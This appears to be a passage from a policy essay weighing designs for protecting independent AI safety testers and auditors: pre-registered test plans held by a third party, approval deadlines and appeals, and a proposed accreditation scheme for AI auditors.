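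This design doesn't keep accounts open, because automated systems would still flag the student. Registration without approval could help. As in the scheme Longpre and colleagues sketched, staff would check a flagged account against the tester's filed plan, but the developer couldn't reject the plan and the tester wouldn't need a recognized institution. OpenAI already has measures milder than a ban, such as extra monitoring, and could use them during the check.

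If researchers registered their test plans with the developer in advance, they could not test how it treats users it doesn't know, and the developer might strengthen only the safeguards mentioned in the plan. Researchers could avoid both problems by filing the plan with a third party that opens it only if the developer suspends their account. An attacker could also file a plan, but doing so would leave a record and would not weaken the safeguards they face. Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement works in practice.

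A developer that requires approval before testing could at least accept a deadline and an appeals process. It might have 14 days to decide, and would have to give reasons for a refusal. If it missed the deadline, the applicant would automatically get legal protection, but not access to a more dangerous model. Applicants could appeal unfair refusals to someone outside the company. These rules would remove much of the delay and some of the arbitrariness, but testers would still need permission for testing that FAR.AI did without it.

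The remaining design takes approval away from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for AI auditors, overseen by a nonprofit body that could revoke accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Safe harbors would protect good-faith research and auditing if auditors followed established good practice. Even without this program, an Illinois law will create some demand for auditors. From January 2028, it will require annual independent safety audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Policy Pulse*.

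An independent approver is a good answer to the charge that companies choose their critics, provided the companies don't control its budget. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and want auditors to be paid in other ways. But accreditation suits established firms much better than students or freelancers, and a government approver can have its own reasons to keep results quiet. Pre-approval would work best for granting privileged access, where somebody has to decide who gets it. People who test the public product from their own accounts should have legal protection without anyone's approval.
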